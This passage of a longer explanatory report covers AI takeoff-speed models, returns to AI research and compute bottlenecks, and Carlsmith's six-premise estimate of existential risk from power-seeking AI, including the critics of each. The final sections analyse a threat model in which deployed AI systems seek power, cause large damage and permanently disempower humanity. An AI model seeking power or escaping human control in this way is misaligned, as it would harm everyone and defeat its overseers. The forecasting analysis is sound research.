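Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson first estimated how quickly they would grow if people paid for more research and larger training runs, but without help from AI. He expected investors to "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, and to start moving a much larger share of the world's chips into the biggest training run. Effective compute would then grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, slowing to 0.4 as developers ran out of spare chips. At an average of 0.5, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

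He then let AI contribute to the work. In the model, each training run determines what share of tasks AI can do, with shares interpolated between the thresholds. AI takes over tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. The research improves algorithms and hardware, economic growth pays for larger training runs, and the next run automates more tasks.

Suppose AI does half the tasks in some kind of research. Human researchers can concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human work, and output at least doubles. AI can also do its own half far more thoroughly than people did. How much this helps depends on how badly the human tasks hold everything else up, which the model represents with a parameter called ρ (rho). If AI does a share *a* of the tasks, then:

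lowest multiple of output = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

highest multiple of output = [1 ÷ (1 − a)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8. These gains are somewhat smaller in the full model because it also includes equipment and experiments that AI workers cannot replace.

A shortcut in Davidson's notes shows roughly what automation does to the length of takeoff. Let *x* be the share of tasks that humans still do, and suppose that without AI's help this share would fall steadily from 1 to 0 in one unit of time. Going from 0.8 to 0, which is the stretch from 20% automation to 100%, would take 0.8 units. If automation multiplies the speed by 1/x, the same stretch takes:

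0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 units

Dividing 0.8 by 0.32 gives 2.5, so automation makes takeoff two and a half times as fast. Davidson's full simulation gave about the same figure.

| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulated runs | 2.9 |

The simulated median is shorter than the best-guess result for two reasons. First, if human-level AI needs little compute, the compute gap between it and AI that can automate 20% of tasks can't be wide, because AI in 2023 was still far from automating 20%. Allowing for this reduces the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. Second, in some runs AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already doing much of the research when the measured takeoff period begins.

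Takeoff took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth. The compute needed for human-level AI affected its length most, followed by the size of the gap. The next most important parameters were how much progress suffers when more researchers work in parallel and how much software improves for a given amount of research. When Davidson lowered the median compute requirement from about 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

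His all-things-considered median was still three years, but the range was wider, from about four months at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th. He gave more probability to very short takeoffs because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and to long ones because the model leaves out delays in collecting data, putting AI to use and moving workers to new jobs.

### A shorter takeoff that starts later

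In Davidson's model, a slow takeoff can bring human-level AI sooner, so people who hope for more time before it arrives may not get it from a slow takeoff.

As a simplified example, suppose human-level AI always needs 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute, and the largest training run today uses 10²⁸. Also suppose effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then grows two and a half times as fast because AI is helping.

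| Gap, in orders of magnitude | Years until takeoff starts | Length of takeoff | Years until human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.4 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.6 | 13.6 |

Narrowing the gap from four orders of magnitude to two halves the length of takeoff. But because the end point stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, the start moves up from 10³² to 10³⁴. Developers then have to cover two more orders of magnitude at the slow speed, before AI can help much. Takeoff starts four years later, and human-level AI arrives about two and a half years later.

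In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) reports that making takeoff two years shorter in his full model delays human-level AI by three years. The table has the same two-to-three ratio, but the exact match is partly coincidence because the full model also changes spending along the way.

People who argue for a fast takeoff are therefore not necessarily predicting that human-level AI will arrive earlier. If they agree with people who expect a slow takeoff about what human-level AI requires, they should expect a longer period of unremarkable progress and then much less warning.

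### What disputants could now name

Many people had treated "fast" and "discontinuous" takeoff as nearly the same idea. Christiano's 2018 post argued that progress would probably be continuous and that takeoff would probably be slow. Davidson agreed that progress would probably be continuous, but showed that takeoff could still be fast if the gap is narrow and effective compute rises steeply. Even leaving aside sudden jumps, he gave a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than five years.

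The old labels could also hide agreement. Davidson expected about three years from 20% automation to 100%, and then less than a year to superintelligence. Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI, so his definition covers only the second period. Two people who shared Davidson's whole forecast could still give very different answers about how long takeoff lasts if they started counting at different points.

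People in the debate could also name the quantity they disagreed about. One old argument for a very fast takeoff is based on a comparison between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are only about three times as large. A network three times as large needs roughly ten times as much training compute. Someone who thinks a chimpanzee could not do 20% of human jobs, even with ideal training, therefore has a reason to estimate the gap at as little as one order of magnitude.

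In his reply about the same parameter, Davidson argues that AI is far better at some tasks than at others, relative to people, because it can memorise huge amounts and never gets tired. It might therefore do 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. He estimates that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating all of them. The chimpanzee argument depends on intelligence being a single scale, so anyone who doubts this has reason to choose a wider gap.

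Kokotajlo used the model to describe his own view. He lowered the requirement for human-level AI to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the gap to two orders of magnitude, and doubled the returns to software research. With those settings, AI could do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress became explosive in mid-2028. He thought this was close to what he already expected. Davidson could see from the exercise which three settings to dispute, though it gave Kokotajlo no independent evidence for 2028. People have also run the model with newer growth rates, as in the 2025 re-run.

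Davidson's claims about impact were looser, and his model doesn't calculate them. He guessed that if developers managed to keep AI under human control, it would take about ten years for AI to go from doing 20% of economic tasks in practice to more than 95%, because of ordinary delays, caution and resistance from workers. If they failed, he expected the impact to come very suddenly.

### What the critics found in the structure

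*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the most detailed review of the draft, calls it close to the best that this kind of analysis can do. It also argues that much of the evidence about the gap measures the wrong thing. The gap in the model is the difference between the easiest and hardest paid tasks for an AI, which may be in entirely different fields. Comparing a weak Go player with a champion shows only the range of skill within one game. The reviewer compares the tasks to a landscape flooded by a rising tide, where the gap is the height of the highest peak above the lowest ground. Comparisons of brain size and IQ can only show that the gap is at least a certain size. Davidson had weighed such figures against larger ones to get a middle estimate, but the reviewer would keep the larger figure, which would lengthen takeoff.

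The reviewer's second main objection is that the model multiplies hardware by software. In one published comparison, a newer type of network's advantage over an older one grew as compute increased. If that trend continued from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, treating the advantage as a constant multiple would understate it by a factor of about 150. Three such breakthroughs would raise the error to a factor of several million, and human-level AI would arrive much sooner than the model implies.

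Another critic read the code and found that Davidson's program calculates the requirements for early automation from the size of the gap above 20%. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute but leaves the 20% threshold alone, so that the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven. The requirement for automating 5% of tasks then falls by more than a factor of ten, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier, although the new belief about hard tasks gives no reason to expect either change. When the critic rewrote the code so that the requirements for early tasks did not change, takeoff under the new settings lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

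Davidson, who had helped to improve the critique before publication, answered that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched below it too. That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't justify the spacing in the code. As the critic noted, Davidson had written elsewhere that he expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. In the code, the whole distance below 20% is only half the distance from 20% to 100%.

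The same critic objected to the rule that slower takeoff means earlier human-level AI. The rule holds when a user widens only the gap, but whatever makes the hard tasks hard might also make AI less useful in research. The critic widened the gap to seven, changed ρ from −0.5 to −1.25, and removed the option to make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think longer. Takeoff became slower and human-level AI came later, even though the compute required for it stayed the same. In the formula above, the change to ρ alone reduces the largest possible gain from automating half the tasks from 8 times to about 3.5 times. Davidson's mechanism is sound, but a forecaster can't rely on the direction of the effect without considering what else would change.

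Readers also raised economic objections, and Davidson conceded several of them. In the model, workers move immediately from automated tasks to the remaining ones. He agreed that this makes takeoff too fast, but thought it mattered little for AI research, where he expected AI to take over parts of jobs more than whole jobs. He called it a significant weakness that the model does not calculate whether investors would profit from larger training runs. The model also has no input for data. The critic who read the code described a future in which AI automates easy tasks quickly, but good data for the hard ones runs short and investors lose interest. Takeoff could then last more than ten years without an enormous compute requirement, a combination Davidson had found hard to produce in his model.

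New kinds of work are a further problem, because automating every task people did in 2020 might still leave them with jobs that did not exist then. Davidson suggested including these new tasks in the requirement for human-level AI and making ρ more negative. But the user would then have to know which jobs will exist when human-level AI arrives. That depends on the date and speed of takeoff, which the model is supposed to predict.

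### Changes the model has no input for

Davidson assumes that developers reach human-level AI by improving and enlarging systems of the current kind. In his model, better algorithms only reduce the compute needed. This reduction speeds up as research grows but never comes in a sudden jump. If someone discovered a different and much more efficient way to build AI, a user could imitate the effect by lowering the compute requirement or narrowing the gap, but couldn't use the model to estimate when the discovery would happen.

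Davidson tried to strengthen the chimpanzee argument for a sudden jump in AI capability. He imagined evolution selecting animals for speed and producing cheetahs and falcons, then accidentally producing humans, who ran slowly but went on to build rockets. He thought this evidence was two or three times as likely if AI could improve suddenly through a new technique than if it couldn't, which would raise a 3% probability to between 6% and 8%. He put about 6% on a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, but that figure did not come from the model.

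The reviewer took the possibility more seriously, and would not have been shocked if a trick like chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, had brought AI to human level within a few years. They saw chain of thought as a change in kind that measures of algorithmic efficiency do not capture. Developers have since made large gains this way, but it is debatable whether these gains fall outside Davidson's model, because he had included an option for replacing training compute with thinking time. He estimated that using this option would bring human-level AI about five years closer. It was switched off in the version the reviewer read, and they urged him to switch it on. His published median date of 2043 for human-level AI allows for this substitution.

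The reviewer thought takeoff could be slower than Davidson forecast if his kind of model applied, and gave the gap as the reason. They also saw a good chance that some unforeseen trick would make takeoff much faster, but the model had no parameter they could change to represent that.

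## Whether the takeoff parameters can be measured

Naming a parameter helps settle an argument only if somebody can measure it. Much of the takeoff debate is now about whether AI could keep speeding up AI research without any new chips, a scenario forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. The answer depends largely on two parameters, which are how much progress additional research brings as the easy ideas run out and how far additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

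### Returns to research

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* starts from an equation for innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much useful work a computer gets from a given amount of computation, and let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × R^c

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent c describes how much that speed rises with more research, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

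Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives:

growth rate of A = A^(c − b)

The growth rate rises as software improves if c is larger than b, and falls if c is smaller. Progress therefore accelerates only if r = c ÷ b, the return to research, is greater than 1. Here is a case on each side of the threshold, with b set to 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months:

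| Doubling of software | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 5th | 21 | 7 |
| 10th | 42 | 3 |
| All ten together | 242 | 70 |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the total time never exceeds 93 months however many doublings there are. AI 2027 used a superexponential curve that worked the same way, but simply chose 10% as the reduction in time per doubling. Here the reduction depends on b and c, which researchers can at least try to estimate from a technology's history.

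No real company could follow the equation all the way, because it would have about ten hours to complete the fiftieth doubling. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that these models leave out the time each pass through the feedback loop takes.

### Estimates from chess engines and other software

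Epoch AI had its best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

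Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives 90% intervals for four other kinds of software. For these, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. The 90% interval for chess can be calculated from the standard error.

| Software | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.58 to 1.08 |
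| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold at once) | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, so people who expect an explosion and people who don't can both find support in these estimates. Epoch AI puts most weight on chess, because each of the other estimates rests on a single data point. But testing a chess engine is an experiment run on a computer, so the chess figure may reflect the returns to experiments more than the returns to thinking. The computer vision and reinforcement learning figures concern how efficiently systems learn, whereas the equation concerns how many AI researchers the same chips can run.

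Other models then used these estimates as inputs. Epoch's economic model, *GATE* (2025), uses a default return of 1.25 from the same research and allows about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in b. A tenfold range centred on the default would run from about 0.4 to 4. A reader who saw only the default would not know that the estimate for the best-measured case was below 1.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation of the explosion for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They also needed to estimate how far software can improve before it reaches a physical or practical limit, which they did by interviewing people and asking others to review the answers. In a comment, one of the two authors accepted that the true uncertainty about this limit was much wider than the range they had used.

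### When computing power runs short

Epoch AI's equation assumes that thinking alone drives progress, but researchers also have to test their ideas on chips. Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on computing power and labour, it is:

output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Davidson's 2023 model used the same kind of exponent for human and automated tasks. When ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If compute stays at 1, output can therefore never exceed a ceiling:

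highest output = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

The ceiling is 2², or 4, if ρ is −0.5, and 2⁵, or 32, if ρ is −0.2.

| Increase in labour, with compute fixed | Output at ρ = −0.5 | Output at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 times | 10 times |
| 1 million times | 4.0 times | 24 times |
| Unlimited | 4 times | 32 times |

With ten times the labour, the two exponents give nearly the same result, so a company that had multiplied its staff by ten could hardly tell which ceiling it faced. The ceilings also depend on the weights, and fall to 2.25 and 7.6 if compute has two-thirds of the weight.

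Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies the formula to the pace of software progress. At −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would increase the pace only about 30-fold. That would still compress a year of progress into about 12 days, so a very disruptive burst is possible despite the ceiling. But the ceiling rules out endless acceleration on fixed chips, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves.

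### One set of records, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour replaces compute. They report this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). There is a ceiling only if σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu used price changes to estimate σ. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58 from the size of that response. At that value, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise output about 330-fold in the equal-weight formula, with no extra chips.

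They also tried a version that counts experiments near the size of a company's leading models, since progress may require experiments on that scale. To get this count, they divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

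The two answers differ because experiments can get more expensive while computing gets cheaper. If the price of computation falls tenfold but leading models need a thousand times more of it, a near-frontier experiment costs a hundred times as much. Both answers start from the fact that spending shifted from salaries to computing. If computing was getting cheaper, the shift suggests that it can replace people. But if the cost of experiments was rising faster than wages, the shift suggests that companies kept paying more for them because they could not do without them.

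The data are too poor to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts don't separate researchers from operations staff, and they had only 27 yearly observations. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. The lower estimate is only about one standard error below 1, but in the equal-weight formula it implies a ceiling of about 325 times, while 2.58 implies no ceiling.

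Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives some support to the version based on experiments. His team found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and validate. But more efficient software could let a company run more experiments on the same chips, if it didn't use the whole gain to train better models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realize and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

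### The strength of the feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. In their model this happens if:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

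They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They used past models to set the last factor at 6.5, or about 15 index points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each appeared to triple every year. The middle factor must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

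Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the real figure was at most about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The researchers concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough, although it appeared to be getting stronger.

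Their result depends heavily on the return to research. They list several published estimates of algorithmic progress, and putting each into the calculation, with everything else unchanged, moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5x (pretraining, leading models) | 0.83 | 18% |
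| 3x (the value they used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9% is enough, which reverses the conclusion. The return may also be lower than 1. *Estimating Idea Production* says that dividing one growth rate by another probably overestimated returns substantially for chess. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies spend so much on running AI coders, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

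The 9% is uncertain too. It is an average over 16 points, and if the whole fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they point out that people's work is only one input to research. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at Google and OpenAI adds to this doubt. If higher scores change little in a company's daily work, each point adds little research effort and the loop is weak.

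The pace of AI progress would not reveal how strong the feedback from AI self-improvement is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, that compares the strength of this feedback with the growing difficulty of research. In its model, AI development can pass the critical threshold before anyone sees it accelerate, and rapid progress can come entirely from other sources, such as larger budgets.

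### Who measured the speed-up

Most of the direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies that sell it. Cunningham and colleagues collected these figures:

| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its staff's estimates of their own productivity gain | About 4x |
| METR | Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gain | 1.4x to 2x |
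| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8x |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used for AI coding, over six months to July 2026 | 100x |

None of these is the quantity in the model. The surveys record what people believe about their own work, and engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure measures the share of its research compute used for AI coding. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, the hundredfold growth over six months must have started from less than 1%. The AI Futures Project inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic from METR's report. That estimate is closer to what the model requires because it concerns the pace of progress itself, but it remains open to doubt.

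Outsiders can check some of this from public records. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 analysis that found signs of AI help in contributions to Codex, a codebase OpenAI maintains.

Spending records could provide a better test. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the share they spend on running AI systems that do research shows how much those systems contribute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the research effort gained per point by multiplying this share by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which is the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the existing one. Even with the higher factor, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. Matching the 9% from Anthropic's survey would take between about 30% and 60% of the budget, depending on the factor.

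No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments. If so, the survey and the spending calculation cannot both be right. The survey's estimate may be too high, or the factor of 0.15 to 0.3 may be out of date, since it comes partly from a 2023 study. Knowing the share from even one company's accounts would help show which estimate is wrong.

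Measuring how well labour and compute can substitute for each other would take more effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, which would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### Parameters added since 2023

Even good measurements of r and σ would leave out other parameters that modellers now consider important. In a July 2026 report, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that millions of automated researchers may achieve less than expected because someone has to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI technology: the same chips can do more research, and fewer tasks need a human. It leaves to later work the question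 of whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may improve only some of the algorithms that a system needs. If two processes each use half the computing power and AI makes one of them need almost none, the total falls only by about half, however much more that process improves. A measurement taken while that process is improving could indicate a self-sustaining loop, even though the gains will soon stop. The loop might also improve only the skills that AI research requires, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

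The AI Futures Project gives a central role to research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In its December 2025 model, AI with better taste gets more progress from the same chips, so progress can keep accelerating even if compute is fixed. Whitfill and Wu's second version can represent this effect through a multiplier for how well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from small experiments. If they can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat the multiplier as constant, while someone who expects taste to drive takeoff is in effect predicting that AI will keep raising it.

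This makes the dispute more precise, but taste is harder to measure than headcount or spending. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Its models from 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that AI's research judgment is improving, but it does not show how much more progress the better choices brought, or whether judgment is improving faster than ideas are getting harder to find.

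## Whether multiplying premise probabilities distorts risk estimates

The best-known explicit estimate of how likely AI is to end in disaster comes from Carlsmith (2021). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity into six premises, assigns a probability to each, and multiplies them.

The premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. It also makes plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to capture what power over people would make possible.

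| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
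| 5. This grows until almost all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, ruining humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% because he thought that testing, monitoring and incentives might keep an AI from seeking power in practice, even if nobody could fully control its objectives. He gave the fifth premise 40% as well, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of all human control.

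He rounded the product to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises. He asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell what changed. If he had become surer about the technology and raised the first two premises to 100%, the product would be 9.9%. If he had instead lost confidence in people's ability to recover from a disaster and doubled the fifth premise to 80%, it would be 10.3%.

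### How a long chain can come out too low

Yudkowsky calls the danger in estimates that multiply premise probabilities the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and thought Trump was unlikely to get through them all. His other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who quotes Yudkowsky's criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

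Part of the charge is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Moderate figures look sensible one at a time, but their product shrinks quickly as the list gets longer:

| Probability of each premise | Three premises | Six premises | Ten premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |

A forecaster who is fairly confident of all six premises, at 80% each, therefore judges the conclusion probably false. That is correct if 80% is the right figure for each premise. But if the forecaster chose 80% to sound reasonable, and would have said 95% after more thought, the product is far too low.

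Forecasters may also fail to condition each premise on the earlier ones. Suppose the six premises share a hidden cause, such as how well governments and companies handle new dangers. If they handle them badly, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if they handle them well, each has a 10% chance. Someone who thinks these two cases equally likely should give any single premise 50%, and six of those multiply to 1.6%. But if the first premise is true, the bad case becomes much more likely. Assuming all the earlier premises are true, the second should get 82%, the third 89% and the others about 90%. The correct product is 27%, which is 17 times as high.

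Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule find it hard to apply, because imagining that Trump has won the early contests changes their minds much less than watching him win. He also warns that a list of steps can leave out other routes to the same outcome, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more steps.

Kaufman had estimated the chance that someone frozen after death would later be revived. He replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones, and that the other routes he knew of were too unlikely to matter. He admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He still recommends the method, and points out that businesses use it to predict how many people will get through each step towards a purchase. That is a fair defence of multiplication, but businesses can count how many people get through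 each step, while nobody has such records for APS systems.

### Which side has to prove every step

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so six steps multiply to 1.6% and three steps to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that this estimate was mostly a product of the format.

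Carlsmith expected this criticism and included a three-premise version in his appendix. He gave 65% to the technology, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to the systems then causing a catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the longer version's result, although by Soares's rule a shorter list should give a much higher figure. The test is weak because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent.

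He also rewrote the argument as a list of ways things could turn out fine. Soares objected that this did not help, because catastrophe still required every premise to be true and a single false one meant survival. He suggested instead listing things that survival requires, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these give a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of disaster.

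Carlsmith replied that people might well survive without all three, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. He thought some outcomes really do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. For AI, he thought the argument needed at least three separate claims: that the technology arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. He had also noted in his report that a short list can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

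Carlsmith seems right that most stories of AI takeover include something like his six premises, so ignoring other routes probably left out little risk. The worry about conditioning is more serious. In his replies to Soares, he said he was thinking of raising the probability of the fifth premise, because a world that had let AI do a trillion dollars of damage might be unable to stop it at all.

Claiming to know nothing doesn't remove the difficulty. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a similar model, in which doom requires several layers of protection to fail. He argues that someone with no evidence either way should give doom a higher probability than it might first seem, because of how the layers are related. With six premises, two ways of expressing complete ignorance give results that differ by a factor of nine. Giving each premise a 50% probability yields 1.6% for the conclusion.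 Treating the seven possible outcomes as equally likely, where the chain either breaks at one of the six premises or holds to the end, yields 14%.

### Multiplied and direct estimates

If the format were the main reason for low estimates, people should give much higher answers when they use fewer steps or judge the outcome directly. A few forecasters have done it both ways:

| Forecaster | Six premises multiplied | Other estimate |
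|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6%, from three premises |
| Soares | 69% | 77%, from three premises |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65%, overall judgement |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1%, overall judgement |

The other estimate is higher than the product in three of the four rows, as Yudkowsky would expect. The superforecasters' gap is proportionally the largest, but their 0.2% comes from multiplying the group's median answer for each premise, which may not match what any of them would have calculated. Kokotajlo raised the fallacy himself when he reviewed the report, so he may have deliberately corrected for it. In a 2022 survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, respondents' overall estimates roughly matched the products of their probabilities for the individual steps.

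Soares's two estimates differ by a factor of 1.1, and the lower one is still more than 13 times Carlsmith's. Changing the number of premises does little to close that gap, which comes mostly from Soares's and Carlsmith's different beliefs about AI. None of this shows which estimate is closer to the truth.

### What the premises revealed

Twelve reviewers, including Soares and Kokotajlo, gave their own figures for the report's argument. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters to assess the same premises. The group discussed them and gave final answers in May 2023.

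| Premise | Carlsmith | Range among reviewers | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
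| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

(Soares combined several premises, so only his first and overall figures count towards the ranges. The range for the sixth premise leaves out a reviewer who may have misunderstood it.)

The overall estimates, 1% from the superforecasters and 5% from Carlsmith, don't show that the superforecasters thought APS systems were more likely than he did, the incentives stronger and alignment harder. Their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were far more optimistic about what happens next, and their figures for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%.

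The biggest difference was over the fifth premise, where their figure was an eighth of his. They also disagreed sharply with him about the sixth, but forecasting skill is little help there because it is largely an ethical question about whether a future controlled by such systems would be bad.

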